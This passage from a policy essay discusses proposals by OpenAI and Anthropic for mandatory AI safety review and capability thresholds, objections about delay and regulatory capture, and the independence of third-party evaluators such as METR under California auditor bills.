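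OpenAI also supports mandatory federal rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls for common requirements for testing and independent assessment, limited to the few well-resourced companies that build the most capable systems. By December, OpenAI was proposing shared capability thresholds. At each one, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further, starting with how well people can monitor the model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company had not decided where the first threshold lies or how a developer would pass the check.

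An obvious objection is that review causes delay. British regulators may take six months to review a new production platform, but the platform then runs for decades. AI developers replace their models within months, so a 90-day wait would take up a large part of a model's useful life. A company that waits alone also falls behind those that don't, and OpenAI says that its pauses hurt it competitively. Common rules would remove much of that disadvantage between the companies they bind, though not against a foreign developer that ignores them.

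David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable when a company drafts the law that will govern it, and the leaked bill did little to ease it. But a power to block risky training would apply to Anthropic before a start-up, and Lehane's version would exempt small developers. Lehane points out that the leading companies already largely set their own rules.

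The capture of reviewers is a more immediate worry. In a September essay, Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw.

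In its reviews, METR has given the public information about Anthropic's safety argument that was not in the company's own report, even though, as Gyges rightly says, METR has no power to block a model.

Two Californian bills that OpenAI endorsed in September address the quality of reviewers. SB 813 would set up a process for designating qualified, independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence. Both had passed the legislature and were on their way to the governor when Lehane wrote. Anthropic's leaked draft, by contrast, would not have required evaluators to hold a licence.

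Licensing does not create more experts, and the existing ones move between the same few employers. Of the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, one writer now works at Anthropic, another works at the California emergency office that receives reports under SB 53, and one adviser works at OpenAI. An independence rule as strict as the one for accountants might disqualify many of the people who understand these models well enough to judge an argument about them, so governments may have to train and pay their own experts.
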